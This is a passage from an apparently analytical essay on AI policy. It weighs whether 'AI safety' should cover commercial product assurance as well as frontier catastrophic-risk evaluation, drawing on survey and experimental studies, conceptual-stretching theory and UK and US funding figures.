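One argument for a wider meaning is that the two kinds of testing can share staff and tools. If the company that tests the hospital's chatbot trains engineers to write test questions, estimate margins of error and read an AI agent's logs, a frontier evaluator, which needs the same skills, could later hire them. Public bodies can share work too. In 2024 DSIT planned to collaborate with the AI Safety Institute on assurance research, and techUK now says that NPL and the institute are central to the measurement work in the government's roadmap.

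The overlap has limits. Someone who has spent three years counting dosing errors still doesn't know which laboratory steps novices usually fail at when they try to make a pathogen. Staff can also leave frontier risk work if banks and hospitals pay more than a non-profit evaluator can.

Product testing also has far more customers than frontier evaluation, because many organisations buy AI products but only a handful might hire a frontier evaluator. According to techUK, investors now ask for assurance evidence before investing, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and purchasing teams are starting to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation. A testing company with steady income from these customers could afford to keep a small frontier team between frontier contracts. But nothing obliges it to, and it would have good reason not to if it could sell the team's time to several banks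 instead.

Political support may matter more than sales, because governments can require tests that nobody would choose to buy. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried out messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise respondents. Messages about existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or ruin its future, did worst in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues say this is partly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond best to dangers they can relate to their own lives.

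Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI well below problems such as war and unemployment. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The group, which includes campaigners, concludes that everyday worries can create demand for rules that also reduce the gravest risks.

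That conclusion goes beyond their evidence. A parliament alarmed about children could require age checks on chatbots and do nothing about dangerous capabilities. Product testing wouldn't calm people who fear for their jobs either, because the better a product works, the more likely it is to replace them. New allies may also embarrass the old ones. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an attack that AI safety insiders condemned but some opponents of AI among the general public celebrated.

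A mature testing industry could also make future strict rules workable. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models lets a developer go without an outside evaluator if it can't find a suitable one, so each additional qualified evaluator makes that exception harder to use. But a firm accredited to test company chatbots may not be qualified to test frontier models. Firms that make their money from light checks might also lobby against heavier ones. Scale AI's record is mixed, since it recommended light regulation in 2025 but a year later wanted outside evaluators to test frontier models before release.

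### Vague ideas as "coalition magnets"

The political scientists Béland and Cox use the term "coalition magnet" for an idea that helps people build a coalition behind a policy. The idea must be ambiguous enough to attract groups with different interests, and policy entrepreneurs, people with the power to push a reform, must use it to bring those groups together. One of Béland and Cox's examples is sustainability. A mining company and a conservation charity can both endorse sustainability without agreeing about any particular mine.

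If "AI safety" works this way, we would expect officials to use the phrase to bring together people with different goals, and the coalition to win something frontier researchers couldn't have won alone. Singapore fits the first part. Its digital minister launched accreditation for chatbot testers at a meeting of frontier researchers, and people from testing companies contributed to the research agenda. There is no sign yet that the companies' support has brought frontier researchers new money or binding rules.

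In Britain, the word "assurance" may win allies because people who want economic growth and people who fear powerful AI can both support it. The government announced its £11 million assurance fund in a press release headed *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes the same fund as a way to deal with the novel challenges of transformative AI.

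Comparing countries would be a better test of the theory. Mohun Himmelweit and Lee's *Ideas, Coalition Magnets and Policy Change* does this for early childhood education and care, which Germany, England, South Korea and Japan expanded to different degrees. The same method would suit "AI safety", since Japan and Singapore use the phrase broadly while Britain and the United States have dropped it from their institutes' names. But even a successful coalition may disappoint some members, because the ambiguity that brings them together leaves open who will get the money.

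### The case that breadth weakens the work

Critics of a wider meaning argue that customers pay for tests that reduce their own risks. A hospital buys dosage tests because wrong doses expose it to lawsuits. It has little reason to pay for a test of whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen, since most of the victims would be strangers. If both tests count as AI safety, most of the field's growth will be in commercial tests like the dosage one. Most of the jobs, courses and conference talks will be about those tests too, and students who want to work on preventing catastrophes could end up testing products such as airline chatbots instead.

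However, the hospital would not have spent that money on frontier research, so growth in product testing needn't take anything away from frontier work. The danger is greater where the two compete for resources such as public grants, ministers' attention and people who can design good tests.

Officials could also assume that a developer's models are safe because it has passed an assessment. Suppose a developer has a certificate for managing AI, a "Good" benchmark grade and a report from an accredited tester, all genuine. A minister might conclude that the company has its risks under control, even though nobody has measured what its newest model knows about pathogens. The 2024 safetywashing study found a related problem, that a "safety" score can rise simply because a model has become more capable.

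A government could plausibly make the mistake of relaxing a frontier rule because of a product certificate, but no such case has come to light. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a narrow meaning can mislead too. If "safety" refers only to future catastrophes, a developer can talk about it constantly while resisting effective regulation.

A further objection is that people can endorse a term that covers everything without committing to anything. Sartori's *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970) gave the classic account of this problem. As political scientists studied more countries, they applied familiar terms to new cases by letting the meaning become vague, which Sartori called "conceptual stretching".

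Sartori distinguishes a word's extension, the things it applies to, from its intension, the properties something must have for the word to apply. The proper way to broaden a term is to drop a property. "Civil service" implies a modern state. "Administration" doesn't, so it fits more societies, and "staff", which requires even less, can fit all of them. The properties that remain at each step are clear. Stretching a concept means applying it to more cases without openly dropping any property, which makes it unclear what the word still means.

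His minimum test is that a concept must exclude something. "Group" failed it in a theory that explained politics through groups. The theory's supporters never said what a group was not, so "never and nowhere shall we encounter non-groups".

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety passes. It drops one property, that the harm be catastrophic, and they list research on AI that still falls outside it:

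- questions about power and legitimacy;
- transparency that people value for its own sake;
- justice for people whom AI has already harmed;
- systems meant to help people flourish.

Japan's definition, which adds fairness, privacy, security and transparency to safety, is harder to classify. It sets a stricter standard for systems, which must have every property, but it broadens the field of safety work, because a project on any one property can count. Singapore comes closest to stretching the concept. Its "AI safety initiatives" included tests of a tool that rewrites computer code, and it is hard to think of a fault in an AI product that would fall outside them.

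Sartori described concepts as "data containers" and warned that a container which doesn't separate unlike things collects bad information. Juniper's single total for the AI assurance market has this fault. If a government reported its spending on "AI safety" in the same way, voters couldn't tell whether any of the money went to frontier risk. Béland and Cox's theory suggests that the same vagueness could help to get the spending approved. An ambiguous term may therefore help a coalition win money and then make it hard to check how officials spend it.

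### What should "AI safety" mean?

*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, March 2024) presents the case for a narrow meaning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair need separate names, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Yudkowsky guessed that people who work on AI bias were broadening the term to end work on preventing extinction. He offered no evidence for this, and he was not talking about testing companies.

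Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on existential risk, wanted people to name the specific problem they meant. He thought the field was "maybe at maximum safety coverage before we start using other adjectives". Fifteen months after he said this, the British and American AI safety institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names.

Albergotti also compared AI safety with workplace safety. He suggested that the American agency that protects workers from physical harm would do that job worse if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. Similarly, he feared that work on the risk of biological weapons would suffer if the same people had to decide how much ethnic diversity an image generator should show. Britain's later decision to keep its institute out of arguments about bias suggests he was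 right about the political danger.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Albergotti that "AI safety" had always been a broad term and that Britain's institute was trying to narrow it. American policy partly supports her. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that the 2022 blueprint discussed safety under "Safe and Effective Systems" and included independent audits and protection against discrimination. American officials had connected safety with outside auditing a year before Bletchley. Some researchers were using the term narrowly in the same period, so its history doesn't show which meaning is right.

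Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar had already argued for a broader meaning of AI safety in *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). They called the technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and said that only a "sociotechnical approach", which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it, can limit the present and future dangers of advanced AI.

Testing companies would find this kind of breadth hard to sell. A company can test whether the hospital's chatbot gives the right dose, but a sociotechnical study might examine whether the hospital should replace nurses' advice with a chatbot at all. Some critics distrust the word "safety" however broadly people define it. At the time of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris called for action on the "full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), in *The Siren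 Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that her speech still tied policymaking to "safe AI".

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue for a broad field on the basis of 383 research papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They say that presenting AI safety mainly as the prevention of existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt that risk against safety measures in general. They expect a broader field to attract more stakeholders and funding.

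The review sorted the papers by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify things. The smallest group dealt with "undesirable behavior" and included the few papers directly about existential risk.

The way they selected papers affects this result. They searched for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so they found many by engineers who study robustness. They largely left out online forums and papers without peer review, where much of the work on existential risk appears. They also stopped searching on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so the review can't show how the field changed afterwards. But it shows that a large body of research on everyday failures existed before testing companies had safety institutes to lobby.

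The review gives weaker support for calling product checks "AI safety", because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that covered only one application and offered no wider lessons. They would probably have excluded a routine test of the hospital's chatbot.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini have a more technical reason for keeping the field together. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what its training text contained, so research on one problem may help with the other. They want AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

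They also answer the worry that frontier work would lose priority. In the field they imagine, people rank projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent, so work on catastrophes would come first whenever it ranked highest. But they suspect it will not have more merit than other work, which will not reassure anyone who thinks catastrophic risk is badly neglected. Their argument also depends on funders judging projects on merit alone, while critics of the wider meaning expect funders to favour what is easy to measure or sell.

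*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of today's AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, a government weakened by AI-generated propaganda might handle a pandemic badly. This gives people who fear catastrophe another reason to care about some present harms, but it applies to little product testing, since errors like a misquoted baggage allowance are unlikely to add to existential risk.

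None of these scholars argues that harmless product faults are a safety issue, so their arguments don't support a testing company that calls them one.

### An experiment on distraction

The best evidence on crowding out concerns the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

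Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI, another read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes are within ten years, and how much they would matter.

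The table gives the average effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the scale shown. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for testing many predictions at once.

| What participants rated | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
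| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1–5) | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The existential headlines made people take existential risks more seriously without consistently reducing their concern about immediate ones. In the first study, the headlines increased that concern. The main sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third study. People in every group of the third study rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones.

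Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals thought after reading a few headlines, so *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from their study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, accepts that their result counts against distraction in individuals, but says it leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

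The study also doesn't show whether attention to ordinary harms weakens concern about frontier risk. Hoes and Gilardi tested only whether headlines about frontier risk reduce worry about immediate risks. Their participants were already more worried about immediate risks, and the fact that a few headlines didn't reduce this stronger worry doesn't show that headlines about immediate risks would leave the weaker worry about frontier risk unchanged. The headlines weren't about product testing either. A more relevant experiment would tell some people that a chatbot had passed an "AI safety test" and others that it had passed a "quality test", then ask both groups how much they worry about AI helping terrorists.

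*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions critics' claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry, and more investment doesn't necessarily mean less attention to present harms. Someone who says that product testing crowds out frontier work would similarly need to show that frontier work lost something, that product testing gained it, and that the wider meaning of "safety" caused the shift.

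### Following the money

Budgets offer a rough test of the first two steps. Britain's £100 million in 2023 was an initial investment, not an annual budget. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published its research spending plans to 2030, which can be compared with the contract for the Centre for AI Measurement. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) describes the Centre as a central pillar of the assurance fund.

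| Recipient | Period | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 2025/26 | £66 million | £66 million |
| AI Security Institute | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240 million | £60 million |
| Centre for AI Measurement | April 2026 to March 2030 | £10.5 million | £2.6 million |

Over the same four years, the institute was due to receive about 23 times as much as the Centre. The institute's budget was to fall by £6 million, more than twice the Centre's annual cost, in the month the Centre's contract began, but nothing else suggests that the cut paid for the Centre. DSIT said the institute's funding would maintain its current operations, and the department plans to spend more than £58 billion on research over the period, so the Centre's money could have come from almost anywhere. Still, with a flat budget, the institute can afford less each year as prices and salaries rise.

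In October 2026 the government promised the institute £120 million on top of that plan, and £100 million for a national AI biosecurity laboratory, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The £120 million is about 11 times the entire assurance fund. If it covers the same four years, the institute's average budget rises to £90 million a year.

So far, assurance has not visibly taken money from frontier testing in Britain. But the funding increase doesn't show that product testing helped frontier work. It followed security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the government justified it by citing cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. Growth policy may have made the increase easier to approve, since HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents protection from threats in the same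 package as wider use of AI and support for British AI firms.

A transfer would be much stronger evidence of displacement. If ministers had agreed to the Social Market Foundation's request for £10 million from the safety institute's budget, a documented decision would have moved a known sum from frontier testing to assurance. Without such a document, a fall in one budget and a rise in the other could have separate causes. Budget totals also don't show how the money is spent. The institute could keep its budget but spend more of it on work on fraud, while the Centre could spend some of its money on measuring dangerous capabilities.

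American figures are harder to compare. The centre at NIST still has only $10 million a year. NIST also runs the consortium that is drafting product standards, but the consortium relies largely on its members' work, so its cost to the government would be a poor measure of the scale of the effort. With so small a budget, staff time is probably scarcer than money. If one of the centre's biosecurity specialists spends a month helping the General Services Administration evaluate products, the centre loses a month of that person's frontier testing, whatever happens to the budget.
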